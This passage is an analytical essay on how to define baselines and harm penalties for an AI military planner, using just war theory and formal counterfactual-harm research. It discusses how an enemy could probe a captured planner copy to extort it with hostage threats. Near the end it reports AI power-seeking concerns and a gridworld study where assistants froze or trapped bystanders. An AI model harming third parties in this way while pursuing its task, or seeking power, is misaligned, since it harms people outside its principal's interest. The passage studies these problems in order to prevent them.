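Staff officers are the obvious people to write the default, because they know which roads can carry a convoy and how long a battalion can go without fuel. But they also have an interest in making it lenient, since a default that allows more damage makes their own plans look less harmful. Fixing the default in advance prevents them from adjusting it to a particular plan, but not from making it lenient from the start. Someone outside the headquarters should therefore approve the default and any later changes, and a change should apply only to plans drafted after it. Some changes will be unavoidable, because a default written for the first week of a siege may make no sense by the third month.

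Lawyers can rule out some options, but the law rarely determines which of the remaining ones to use. McMahan quotes the International Court of Justice's 2005 finding that taking towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from Uganda's border "would not seem proportionate" to the cross-border attacks that Uganda had cited. The finding counts against that action but leaves open what Uganda should have done instead. McMahan also quotes Roberto Ago, who wrote for the UN's International Law Commission in 1980 that force in self-defence may have to exceed the original attack, because what matters is the result it is meant to achieve. A wide range of defaults could therefore be lawful. McMahan doesn't think the law could fill this gap by holding states liable for going to war when they could have done more good elsewhere. He expects the attempt to be futile and even counterproductive.

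That leaves political leaders to decide whether the army may hold the line while the town is under siege. This decision changes the artillery plan's penalty in the table from 740 to zero, so it shouldn't be left to whoever configures the software. Unlike staff officers, leaders answer to the public for such choices, but they may prefer to keep the decision vague because nobody can show afterwards that the army departed from an unwritten default.

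Allies who share a planner could restrict the default to options that both of them permit. This can make Hurka's baseline stricter but never more lenient, because removing options can't make the worst remaining one worse. But there may be no option that both permit, for example if one ally's rules require the army to relieve the town and the other's forbid the only plan that could do it.

Enemies will disagree more deeply about which alternatives are permissible. Hurka holds that an aggressor with no just cause can produce no relevant benefits, so none of its attacks can be proportionate. On that view, if the besieging army is the aggressor, its only permissible alternative is to stop, and its planner should lose points for all the harm of continuing. No besieging army would configure its planner that way. The law of armed conflict is more useful as a common standard because it applies the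 same rules to both sides, regardless of who started the war. But an aggressor's planner can then use a lawful continuation of the siege as its baseline and lose no points for the ordinary harm of an unjust war.

Sometimes the two sides disagree both about which alternatives were permissible and about which would have worked. In *Israel's War Against Gazans*, McMahan (2025) argues that Israel could have responded to the attacks of October 7, 2023 by strengthening its defences and negotiating for the hostages instead of fighting a large-scale war. He is replying to Simon Lucas, who thinks the measures McMahan proposed were at least somewhat unlikely to succeed and might have looked like weakness. A designer who asked each of them for Israel's best permissible alternative would get two very different baselines.

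McMahan's reply offers a way to test a claimed permission by applying it to the other side. Lucas approves of the view that a state should bring its captives home by all means available. McMahan answers that this view, applied impartially, would also permit Palestinians to use any means to free people whom Israel has detained. Someone choosing the default for a military planner could similarly ask whether they would accept the same default in the enemy's planner. This question would expose a rule that favours one side, but two armies willing to level suburbs could both answer yes.

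## Counting only the harm the planner causes

A permissible-alternative baseline only works if people agree on what an army may do instead of attacking. McMahan thinks proportionality doesn't depend on that. He writes that it "does not require a comparison between entire possible worlds", only a comparison of the relevant bad effects that an act of defence causes, directly or indirectly, with the relevant good effects it causes. The main good effect is preventing harm that other people would otherwise do. In his view, what the state would or could have done instead of fighting is irrelevant.

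Counting only the harm the planner causes removes two of the problems with the earlier baselines. A state gets no credit for fighting a war instead of committing a genocide, or for the relief of its debtors when it is too busy fighting to collect from them. McMahan calls such gains "opportunity benefits", since they arise only because the war keeps the state from doing some other harm. He excludes them along with opportunity costs, which are the good the state could have done with the same resources.

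### The war and the disease

Counting only the harm the planner causes can leave out many deaths. In McMahan's example, a state can either stop the killing of 10,000 people or eradicate a disease that will kill 100,000. Suppose the war would also kill 500 bystanders. Under the causal account, the planner weighs those 500 deaths against the 10,000 lives but ignores the 100,000 deaths from the disease, because the war doesn't spread the disease and only uses up the money that could have eradicated it. The necessity condition doesn't cover those deaths either, since it applies only to the choice between ways of stopping the killing, and treating the sick is not one of them.

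McMahan would account for these losses with a new principle of jus ad bellum, the part of just war theory about when a state may go to war. The principle would specify when a war is wrong because it rules out something more important. He argues that even if the state is permitted neither to fight the war nor to eradicate the disease, once it decides to spend the money it arguably ought to save the extra 90,000 people. The war would also kill bystanders and soldiers, while eradicating the disease would cost only money. He admits that this is controversial. The state clearly ought to choose the better option when it helps the same people more, or helps them and others too, at no extra cost. This is less clear when the two options help entirely different people, as they do here.

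The causal account has to record how each death comes about. McMahan imagines a strike that would save 20 civilians but kill 10 others as a side effect, which he considers disproportionate. A second strike would also save 20 civilians, but would kill 10 enemy soldiers who alternate between fighting and serving as medics. Each was due to perform a life-saving operation on a civilian the next day, so 10 civilians would die for lack of surgery. McMahan considers this strike proportionate, because the constraint against killing people is stronger than the constraint against preventing their rescue. Either strike would result in 10 fewer civilian deaths than no strike, so comparing total civilian deaths would not distinguish between them.

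Saying that a strike saved 20 people still requires a forecast of what the enemy would otherwise have done to them. McMahan's comparison with doing nothing depends on the same forecast, because he removes the state's own alternatives from the baseline but not the enemy's conduct.

### Harm compared with a default action

A planner needs a definition of "cause" that software can apply. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived untreated. Half of the patients killed by Treatment 2, or 10 percent of all patients, would have lived untreated.

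To measure this difference, their method needs three inputs, and allows a fourth:

- a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each event depends on others
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person
- a default action to compare with
- if wanted, a list of the causal paths that count

Without the list of paths, the harm from an action is:

h(a, x, y) = sum over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

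Here a is the action, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome, ā the default action, and y* an outcome the default might have led to. The formula takes each outcome the person might have had under the default, calculates how much better it would have been than the actual one, counts the difference as zero if it would have been no better, and averages the differences, weighted by probability.

Applying this rule to each resident separately changes the verdict on levelling the suburb. When only total deaths are compared, the plan gets no penalty if the commander may hold the line, because 1,040 people die instead of 1,200. Suppose 30,000 people live in the town and suburb, so the siege would kill 4 percent of them. If the artillery's 1,000 victims faced the same risk as everyone else, about 40 of them would have died in the siege anyway. The plan therefore harms about 960 people. It also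 saves about 1,120, for a net saving of 160 lives compared with holding the line.

Richens and colleagues then subtract λ times the harm from the utility. With λ at zero, a planner will kill one person to save another. With λ at 1, each death the planner causes counts twice. The lives saved by the artillery plan then no longer make up for the deaths it causes, and the plan scores 1,120 − 1,920 = −800 compared with holding the line.

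This kind of penalty also avoids interference. In one of the paper's examples, an AI manages money that Alice has invested and could make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An agent penalized for any variation in her return never makes this trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. Its penalty counts market swings as if the agent had caused them, much as a penalty with a pre-war baseline counts the enemy's shelling against the planner. An agent penalized only for harm never lowers her expected return.

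### Harm compared with a default level of wellbeing

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, d, instead of a default action. It stands for how well off the person should be, given the context. An action x with outcome o harms someone if two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d
- H2: for some alternative action x′ and outcome o′, x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

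An action harms a person if the person ends up below the default level and the action caused this outcome instead of a better one. "Cause" is defined more broadly here than in the usual but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without the action. The analyst may also hold some other facts as they actually were while changing the action, and the action is a cause if the outcome changes under any such combination.

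To turn this into an amount, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use the formula:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

If several alternatives qualify, they take the one that gives the largest harm.

Suppose the woman who lost her brother, her savings and her windows had a wellbeing of 1 before the war, the enemy and the looters reduced it to 0.4, and the defenders' artillery then broke her windows and reduced it to 0.3. With her pre-war life as the default, the harm from the artillery fire is min(1, 0.4) − 0.3 = 0.1, so the defenders' planner's penalty covers only the broken windows.

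But the result depends on which alternatives the designer includes. If the planner could have used the guns to lift the siege and raise her wellbeing to 0.6, the harm rises to 0.3, and most of it is a failure to help her. The two treatments show the same effect:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
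| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

In the last row, treatment 1 counts as harming the 16 percent of patients who die of the disease but would have survived with treatment 2. Richens and colleagues object that this is a smaller benefit, not a harm, and that medicine normally compares a drug with no treatment. The objection seems right for a planner, because if every missed rescue counts as harm, the penalty again becomes an order to reduce the war's suffering by any available means.

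### The shell that lands first

Suppose the planner's side fires a shell at nine o'clock and kills a woman in her house. The enemy had already decided to shell the same house at ten, does so, and would have killed her then. Her utility at the end of the day is 1 if she is alive and 0 if she is dead. The causal model has three equations:

- killed by the first shell = the planner's side fires
- killed by the second shell = the enemy fires, and the first shell has not killed her
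- dead = killed by the first shell or by the second

On the but-for test, the first shell did not harm the woman it killed, since without it she would still have been dead by evening. At most it shortened her life by an hour. The enemy's shell did not harm her either, because she was already dead when it hit the house. Two planners that each expect the other to shell a street could therefore both shell it without penalty.

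The formal definitions give different answers depending on their inputs:

| Definition | Inputs | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Default: hold fire; all paths count | 0 |
| Richens and colleagues | Default: hold fire; leave out the first shell's effect on whether the second kills her | 1 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default level: alive | 1 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default level: dead | 0 |

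In the second row, the analyst imagines that the planner's side does not fire, but the analyst holds fixed the fact that the second shell did not kill her. She then survives, so the first shell harmed her. Beckers and colleagues hold the same fact fixed when they ask whether the first shell caused her death, and with a normal default they too conclude that it harmed her. They also discuss a drone that bombs a refugee camp it has mistaken for a rebel camp, when the rebels were about to kill all the refugees. They hold that the drone harmed the refugees.

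Most people would agree that whoever fired the first shell killed the woman, but a penalty that counts only the deaths a planner causes doesn't separate people who could still be saved from those who will die anyway. Suppose the planner must hit one of two streets, each with ten residents, and the enemy will destroy the first street an hour later whatever happens. Ten people die if the planner hits the first street and twenty die if it hits the second, yet the penalty is ten in both cases. A designer who wants the penalty to reflect who did the killing would therefore still need the but-for count to choose between the streets.

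Holding facts fixed can also give the wrong answer. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch the river. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If the analyst holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier under the definition used by Beckers and colleagues. But a rescue attempt would have made that sharpshooter fire. Richens and colleagues conclude that the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way.

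### Which paths to leave out

A designer can't avoid these problems by always leaving out the same kind of path. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with identical causal models. In one, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which stops a second thief from taking two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead because she can't otherwise stop someone from torturing him to death. They want to say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not, so they leave out the path through the prevented event in the first case and include it in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives analysts too much freedom to choose paths that produce the result they want, and ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues reply that the two cases involve different questions about harm, and that researchers who estimate treatment effects also have to specify which paths they mean.

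The reply may satisfy a researcher, but a planner's designers have to choose the rule before they know which case it will apply to. Suppose the planner orders the evacuation of a street that the enemy is about to shell, and an old man breaks his hip on the stairs. If the designers exclude the causal path through the shelling he escaped, as they did for the woman, the evacuation counts as harming him.

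Beckers and colleagues offer an optional third condition that separates these two cases. An action does "strict harm" only if the person would have been at least as well off under the alternative, with no facts held fixed. The shell that killed the woman meets this condition, because she would have been dead either way. The evacuation does not, because the old man would have died in his flat. They expect harm and strict harm to differ only rarely, but in a war people often suffer a smaller injury that spares them a greater one. The condition still doesn't settle every case. If soldiers take half a family's savings before enemy looters can take everything, they do no strict harm, just as the thief who takes a dollar does none. Paths through the enemy's choices are harder still, because the planner's action may provoke those choices.

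### Where the baseline remains

These definitions still need a baseline. Richens and colleagues say that harm has no meaning without a comparison, and they leave the choice of baseline to whoever asks the question. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, but a shop clerk would harm him by keeping clubs he had already paid for. The army's water deliveries raise the same question of what the army owes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives another formal definition of causal harm, which also measures harm relative to a baseline decision.

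Choosing a default action may mean choosing between the earlier baselines again. If the default for the dawn barrage is never having ordered it, the penalty counts the 30 civilians and any refugees who arrive later, but if the default is doing nothing more tonight, it counts none of them. A default action also does no harm compared with itself, so if the staff's plan is the default and the planner adopts it, the 20 civilians it kills add nothing to the penalty. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection using the example of a standard medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction. Using a default level of wellbeing avoids the problem. Richens and colleagues reply that the analyst can choose no treatment as the default, which is true, but the designer then has to notice the problem in advance.

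Changing the default from one comparison to the next can also leave most people worse off than under the first one. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three options for tuberculosis patients. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment does, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones do. A hospital that made each new treatment the default for the next comparison could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though at least two-thirds of patients are better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. This can happen because the method counts how many patients do better or worse, but not by how much. All three options have the same average outcome, 3.5 on the example's six-point scale.

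Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average wellbeing, which can't produce such a circle. But that comparison can't distinguish the treatment that kills patients from the one that fails to cure them, since both have the same survival rate. A planner can avoid the circle more simply by scoring every plan against one default, because each plan then has a single score.

The causal approach makes the choice of default matter less in the plainest cases. With holding the line as the default, the artillery plan's penalty was zero when the designers compared totals, and about 960 when they compared what happened to each person. If they also leave out the enemy shells that would have killed some of the same people later, the penalty is the full 1,000. The remaining disagreement is mostly about omissions and about injuries that prevent worse ones.

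### Training an agent with the penalty

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to avoid harm relative to a reference action. Their method has two stages. It first adjusts each outcome in a set of recorded decisions:

adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the estimated probability that the chosen action gave a person a worse result than the reference would have, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A standard learning algorithm then finds the policy with the highest adjusted outcomes over time. The reference can also be an existing policy, such as the way an army's staff already plans.

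They tested the method on simulated data and on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations to choose from. Without the penalty, the agent had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With it, the harm rate fell by 51 to 76 percent, to between 0.065 and 0.130, depending on β and one statistical assumption. The average outcome also fell, by 6 to 19 percent, to between 4.90 and 5.70. The treatments in the original records did worse than either agent, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

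This is good evidence that an agent can learn from such a penalty without becoming useless. The harm rate would be the wrong measure for a war because it counts a broken window and a death equally, but Li and colleagues also give a version that counts the size of the loss. It is harder to replace their assumptions that patients are independent of one another and that the same treatment in the same condition keeps the same average effect over time. In a war, a single shell can harm everyone in a street, and an enemy who has seen a tactic once may be ready for it the next time.

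## Whether the enemy's reactions count against the planner

Suppose the planner opens the road to the besieged town, and the enemy responds by shooting 200 people in a village it holds. The planner's side did not kill them, but they would be alive if the road had stayed closed. Saba Bazargan, in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, calls such deaths enabled harms, meaning harms that the enemy commits only because one side fights, and against that side's will. The term covers more than atrocities. If a state starts an unjust war and its victim bombs the state's barracks in reply, the state has enabled the losses there.

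A penalty that compares total deaths includes the 200 villagers automatically. A penalty that counts only the harm the planner causes needs a rule for them, because the harm passes through the enemy's decision. A designer can write the rule as a weight, w:

penalty = λ × (deaths the planner's side causes + w × enabled deaths)

Bazargan finds three positions among philosophers of war, which correspond to a weight of zero, a weight of one and something in between.

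### How much an enabled death should weigh

The argument for giving the enemy's reactions zero weight is based on the enemy's freedom. The officer who orders the shooting could refuse. On some theories of action, nothing outside a free person causes that person's choices. If that is right, and people are responsible only for what they cause, the planner isn't responsible for the shooting.

Bazargan imagines two ways to save ten innocent people. The first kills one innocent person, and the second leads somebody else to kill a million. If those million deaths have a weight of zero, the second way seems to do less harm, so the necessity condition requires us to choose it. Hurka reaches a similar result for whole wars. If a state has a just cause, the enemy is wrong to resist, so every death that follows from the resistance would be the enemy's responsibility. Proportionality would then have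 given NATO no reason not to fight for Czechoslovakia in 1968, even if it knew that a nuclear war would follow.

These cases rule out a weight of zero but do little to narrow down the right weight. In Bazargan's example, any weight above one in a million gives killing one person the lower penalty.

Bazargan attributes to McMahan the view that harms from the enemy's reactions count fully against the planner. This view is appealing because the villagers die whoever kills them, and the planner's side foresaw their deaths. In *Proportionality and Time*, McMahan applies similar reasoning to a government's own soldiers. Although the enemy would kill them, the government must count their expected deaths before ordering them to fight, so the enemy's response can make a war disproportionate.

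Giving full weight to a death the planner enables means counting it as much as the death of a civilian whom the planner's own shells kill unintentionally. This doesn't treat the planner's side as murderers, because they only foresee the villagers' deaths, while the enemy kills the villagers deliberately, which Bazargan holds is worse. It also doesn't excuse the killers, since Bazargan and Hurka both accept that one death can count fully against each side.

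Hurka doubts that all deaths from the enemy's reactions count against fighting a war. If winning a just war will prompt fanatics to blow themselves up, he argues, their own deaths surely don't count. Bazargan replies that these deaths count for less because the bombers chose to die, regardless of who provoked the attack, so the example doesn't show that their victims' deaths should count for less.

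A more serious objection comes from the war against Nazi Germany. Bazargan reports David Rodin's suggestion that defeating Germany may have caused more harm than it averted. If that is true, and if the Allies had to count everything Germany did while fighting them, their war was disproportionate. Bazargan suspects that giving the enemy's harms full weight would condemn virtually every war as people now fight them, including those with just causes. Some pacifists would welcome this result. The objection also depends on what counts as a benefit, because the defeat of Nazism may have had value beyond the lives it saved. But a planner whose score consists mainly of deaths would not count that value unless a commander added it to the reward.

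Bazargan calls the middle position common sense and lists Hurka among its supporters. But in the 2005 article that Bazargan cites, Hurka leaves the question "unresolved" and says that full weight "may even be correct". He also shows that a reduced weight can mean many things, depending on how large the reduction is and which cases it covers.

One rule Hurka considers reduces the weight of a harm only if the victims themselves made the wrongful choice, or if the enemy's choice merely affected how much harm our act did, without starting a new harmful process. His example of the second case is the 1991 bombing of Iraq, which initially killed about 2,000 civilians. Many more died later because of damage to water filtration plants, and the Iraqi government could have saved some of them by repairing the plants faster. The rule would reduce the weight of those later deaths, but not of the 200 villagers'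 deaths, because the enemy started a new harmful process when it shot them. A designer who adopted this version of the middle position would still count reprisals in full.

Hurka also thinks it matters who is fighting. Suppose a nation successfully defends itself against its eastern neighbour. This persuades its western neighbour to build up an army, which eventually leads to another war further west. Few people would say the nation should have surrendered to prevent this. The same worry is much more persuasive when outsiders are considering an intervention. A designer could therefore give such reactions less weight for a country under attack than for one that joins somebody else's war.

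### When the planner's side governs the territory

Bazargan accepts a reduced weight in general but argues that the reduction does not apply to an occupying army. The argument starts with an example in which a serial killer is at large and the police have caught a former associate who hates him and has killed fewer people. If they armed and released her, she would probably find and kill him, and fewer people would die overall. Bazargan thinks no police force may do this, because the police have a special duty to prevent murder, so a murder they enable counts as heavily as a death they cause unintentionally.

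An army that takes over a territory becomes its government in practice and takes on a similar duty to the people there. If its presence leads insurgents to attack those people, the attacks count fully against the planner (w = 1). The International Court of Justice used related reasoning when it held Uganda responsible for other groups' abuses in the district it occupied.

Bazargan answers three objections. Soldiers are not trained to investigate crimes, but this only narrows their duty to preventing the gravest attacks, by cruder means such as armed patrols. An occupier may lack legitimacy, but if that weakened the duty, a tyrant could use the same excuse for neglecting the population. Finally, an occupier may be doing all it can. Bazargan replies that the occupier knew beforehand that it would enable the attacks, and can still stop them by leaving. I find the second half less convincing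 because, in Bazargan's main example, the occupier invaded to stop ethnic cleansing, which the insurgents would resume if it left too soon. Bazargan does allow that preventing a much worse evil can justify breaking the duty.

The main historical case is Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Insurgents deliberately killed thousands of Iraqi civilians, largely to undermine the coalition's security and reconstruction effort and to threaten people they saw as collaborators. Because the coalition was governing the country, Bazargan would count these deaths in full, as well as the looting of the National Museum of Iraq between 10 and 12 April 2003.

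A state that only bombs a country from the air doesn't govern the territory, so it keeps the reduction even if its bombs destroy the local police. This would give a planner a bad incentive to destroy the police and stay out. Suppose bombing alone leads to 1,000 murders that would not otherwise have happened, and sending in troops would cut the number to 600. At half weight, the penalty for bombing alone is 500 points. The penalty for occupation is 600, because its enabled deaths count in full. Bazargan is judging whole wars and doesn't propose a scoring rule, but a designer who turned the argument into one would have to prevent this, perhaps by using the same weight for both plans whenever the planner's side removes the existing police.

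### Clark's warning before Kosovo

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serb forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, had warned U.S. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright that Serb forces would "almost certainly" attack civilians and that NATO would be unable to prevent it, according to his memoir, which Bazargan quotes. *Wesley Clark's War* (2001), a review of the memoir in Air & Space Forces Magazine, adds that Clark described a race between the air strikes and the Serb forces on the ground, and said the Serb forces "can win the race" in the short term.

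Yugoslav forces killed and expelled people on a very large scale. An independent commission later estimated that about 10,000 people died between 24 March and 19 June, nearly all of them Kosovar Albanians killed by those forces. According to the commission's summary, reproduced on the website Balkan Witness, about 863,000 civilians fled or were driven out of Kosovo, and another 590,000 lost their homes but stayed in Kosovo.

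Some of this was not enabled harm, because it would have happened anyway. In Frontline's interview *General Wesley Clark*, Clark said there would have been a campaign of ethnic cleansing even if NATO had done nothing. He said Serb operations had already made 300,000 to 400,000 people homeless in 1998. He also said NATO had known mass expulsion was possible but had not thought it the most likely outcome. This is hard to reconcile with "almost certainly", although a commander can expect attacks on civilians without expecting the enemy to empty most of a province.

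Bazargan writes that the bombing foreseeably triggered the worst atrocities. The commission concluded that the bombing created conditions that made them feasible but did not provoke them, since the expulsions were systematic and deliberately organised. This disagreement matters less for a penalty than it seems, because enabled harm depends on what the enemy would have done without the bombing, whether the bombing gave it a motive or only an opportunity. Suppose Yugoslav forces would have killed 6,000 of the 10,000 anyway. Then NATO enabled 4,000 deaths, which count as 2,000 at half weight. The 6,000 is invented, and the result depends on it as much as on the weight.

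### Civilians used as shields

An enemy can also influence an attacker by placing civilians around a target. Bazargan does not count the deaths of these human shields as enabled harm, because the attacker's own weapons kill them. But the enemy's wrongful choice contributed to the deaths, so we can again ask whether they should count for less.

Hurka thinks harm to people who choose to stand in front of a target clearly counts for less, but still counts. If two depots are equally valuable and volunteers are shielding only one, the attacker should hit the other.

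People disagree much more about civilians who have no choice. During the Vietnam War, guerrillas hid among villagers, and writers such as Paul Ramsey and William V. O'Brien put most of the responsibility for civilian deaths on the guerrillas. In 2003, Iraqi troops retreated into the city of Nasiriyah, and the commander of a U.S. artillery battalion firing on it said those troops were responsible for any civilian deaths.

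The law offers some support to both views. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, but adds that one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka takes this to suggest that the shields' deaths count in full. By contrast, the British defence ministry's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict allows an attacker to discount them, according to Bazargan. Bazargan thinks that even if the manual is right in general, an occupying army can't use the discount, because it would be killing people it has a duty to protect.

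Hurka explains why philosophers have not settled the dispute. They can't appeal to agreed judgements about cases, because people disagree sharply about Vietnam and about Israel's attacks on Hezbollah. The general principles also conflict. One is that an attacker should take the situation as it is, and that whether an attack will kill civilians matters far more than how they came to be there. The other is that an enemy should not gain protection by behaving worse, as it would if hiding behind civilians made attacks on it impermissible.

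Sloane's *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* examines a practical test that Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit proposed. In their example, Hezbollah captures an Israeli kibbutz and shields itself with civilians, who may be Israeli citizens, sympathetic foreign volunteers, foreign protesters against Israel or villagers brought from Lebanon. They argue that the Israeli army should accept the same risk to the civilians in all four cases, so the harm it would tolerate if they were Israelis is the limit for everyone. In a planner, this would mean using one λ for all civilians, with no reduction for shields.

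Sloane objects that this makes the limit depend on how much a state values its own people, so a regime like North Korea's could kill enemy civilians freely as long as it was equally careless with its own. Sloane also argues that many people think a state may favour its citizens to some extent, and that no army has ever treated its own civilians and the enemy's equally. The first objection matters most to a designer, who would need a fixed upper limit, which the test can't provide. The last matters less, because a designer can give every civilian the same weight in software even if no army has done so.

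Sloane also quotes the legal scholar Robin Geiss, who observes that much weaker parties have adopted human shields as a strategy against stronger opponents. If so, the weight affects how many shields the enemy uses. Suppose destroying a depot is worth 30 points and λ is 1. An enemy can protect the depot by moving 31 civilians into it at full weight, or 61 at half weight.

### An enemy that knows the penalty

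An enemy army watches the planner's side and acts on what it expects that side to do next, whereas the vase on the conveyor belt moves the same way whatever anyone expects. The enemy's reactions therefore make "doing nothing" ambiguous in a new way.

Suppose the defenders' guns stay silent tonight. If the enemy expects them to fire tomorrow, it keeps its distance, and its shelling kills 40 people. If it learns that the guns will never fire again, it storms the town and kills 2,000. The planner does nothing tonight in both cases. To define the baseline, a designer therefore has to describe a whole strategy, including how the planner's side would respond to an attack and what the enemy knows about this. The designer then has to model the enemy's reply to that strategy as well as its reply to the plan:

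enabled deaths = max(deaths the enemy causes in reply to the plan − deaths it causes in reply to the default, 0)

If the enemy would kill 240 people in reply to the plan, the plan enables 200 deaths relative to a baseline in which the enemy's guns might fire tomorrow. Relative to a baseline in which they will never fire, it enables none, so the penalty doesn't count the reprisal.

Hurka makes a related point about the months before the 1991 Gulf War, when some governments wanted to negotiate an Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait. A deal would probably have required concessions over disputed islands, and future aggressors would then have seen that invading a neighbour pays. Hurka argues that once an aggressor has attacked, the old status quo may no longer be available, because failing to resist also changes what others do.

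An enemy can also exploit the penalty. Suppose opening the road is worth 400 points, the operation will kill 50 civilians, and λ is 1. The enemy announces that if the road opens, it will shoot 500 villagers. On the enemy's own scale, keeping the road closed is worth 100 points, and the shooting would lose it 20 points through lost troops and foreign support.

| Planner's choice | Enemy's reply | Planner's score, w = 1 | Planner's score, w = 0.5 | Planner's score, w = 0 | Enemy's score |
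|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the line | No reprisal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Open the road | No reprisal | 350 | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| Open the road | Shoots 500 villagers | −150 | 100 | 350 | −20 |

Once the road is open, the enemy gains nothing by shooting the villagers and loses 20 points, so the planner might expect it to back down. The threat works only if the enemy makes it credible, for example by giving a local commander standing orders or by carrying out earlier threats. If the enemy's reactions count at full weight, the planner then compares −150 with 0 and leaves the road closed, so the enemy gets what it wants without shooting anyone.

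To achieve this, it has to threaten more than 350 people, or more than 700 at half weight. Reducing the weight therefore makes extortion harder, but an enemy that controls enough villages can still succeed.

If enabled harm has zero weight, no threat changes the planner's choice, and an enemy that knows this has less reason to make one. I think this is a better argument for ignoring enabled harm than the one about free choice. But the planner then scores 350 whether the villagers live or die. If it could open the road more quietly, killing 51 civilians instead of 50 but provoking no reprisal, it would reject that plan because it scores one point worse, and the enemy would shoot 500 people.

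Ignoring enabled harm also deters only those reprisals that the enemy uses as leverage. Yugoslav forces in Kosovo were carrying out an organised campaign to expel Albanians, and nothing suggests they would have stopped if NATO had announced that it would disregard the victims.

A designer could try to give no weight to killings that the enemy threatens in order to influence the planner, and full weight to those it would commit for other reasons. The planner would then have to judge the enemy's motives, which the enemy can disguise. If the enemy carried out a threat that the planner had ignored, 500 people would die for the sake of discouraging later threats. Political leaders should decide in advance whether to accept such deaths.

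Giving in can also lead to more threats, because an enemy that keeps one road closed by threatening a village is likely to do the same at the next town. If headquarters scores each operation separately, the penalty for leaving the road closed doesn't include these later threats.

An enemy could exploit a human commander's reluctance to cause deaths in the same way, but it would have to guess how strong that reluctance is. If the enemy captures a copy of the planner, it can run the software repeatedly to find exactly how many hostages change the recommendation. Every headquarters that uses the same version will have the same limit. Keeping w secret helps for a while, but an enemy can estimate it after watching enough decisions.

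### Other agents in the same world

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation were both designed for a single agent, and their formulas treat everyone else as part of the environment. Koen Holtman, who has worked on related measures, criticised this in a discussion with Turner and Krakovna. He argued that an AI system's pursuit of power becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two power-seeking parties with different goals interact, so researchers need models with at least two players whose power can be compared.

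Turner replied that a minimal safe design would only have to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself, without tracking anyone else's. That may be enough to stop a planner from taking over a telephone network, but it does not help with reprisals. Turner acknowledged in the same discussion that some effects, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, are too distant to register as a change in the agent's own abilities. A massacre in a village 200 kilometres away may also leave a planner as able to pursue its auxiliary goals as before.

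In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how an assistant that serves one person can affect another. They placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant learned to help only the user.

Yang and colleagues measured empowerment, which is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Suppose a bystander has four equally likely moves, each leading to a different square. The moves then carry two bits of information about where the bystander ends up. If someone has frozen the bystander in place, all four moves lead to the same square and carry no information. Yang and colleagues calculated empowerment over three steps and counted the bystander as disempowered if it was lower with the trained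 assistant than with one that acted at random.

The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. One version of each assistant was trained to increase the user's empowerment, and the other to infer the user's goal and help reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
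|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had a reason to harm the bystander. Some blocked the bystander's goal by standing on it, and some left the bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user. In the last row, the assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the two people came near each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone.

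Reachability measures can miss a loss of control. Suppose soldiers put a barrier on a bridge and raise it only when they choose. Villagers can still reach the other bank, so that state remains reachable, but they no longer decide when to cross. A planner that commandeers roads for its own convoys could do the same to a relief agency without increasing a penalty based on reachability.

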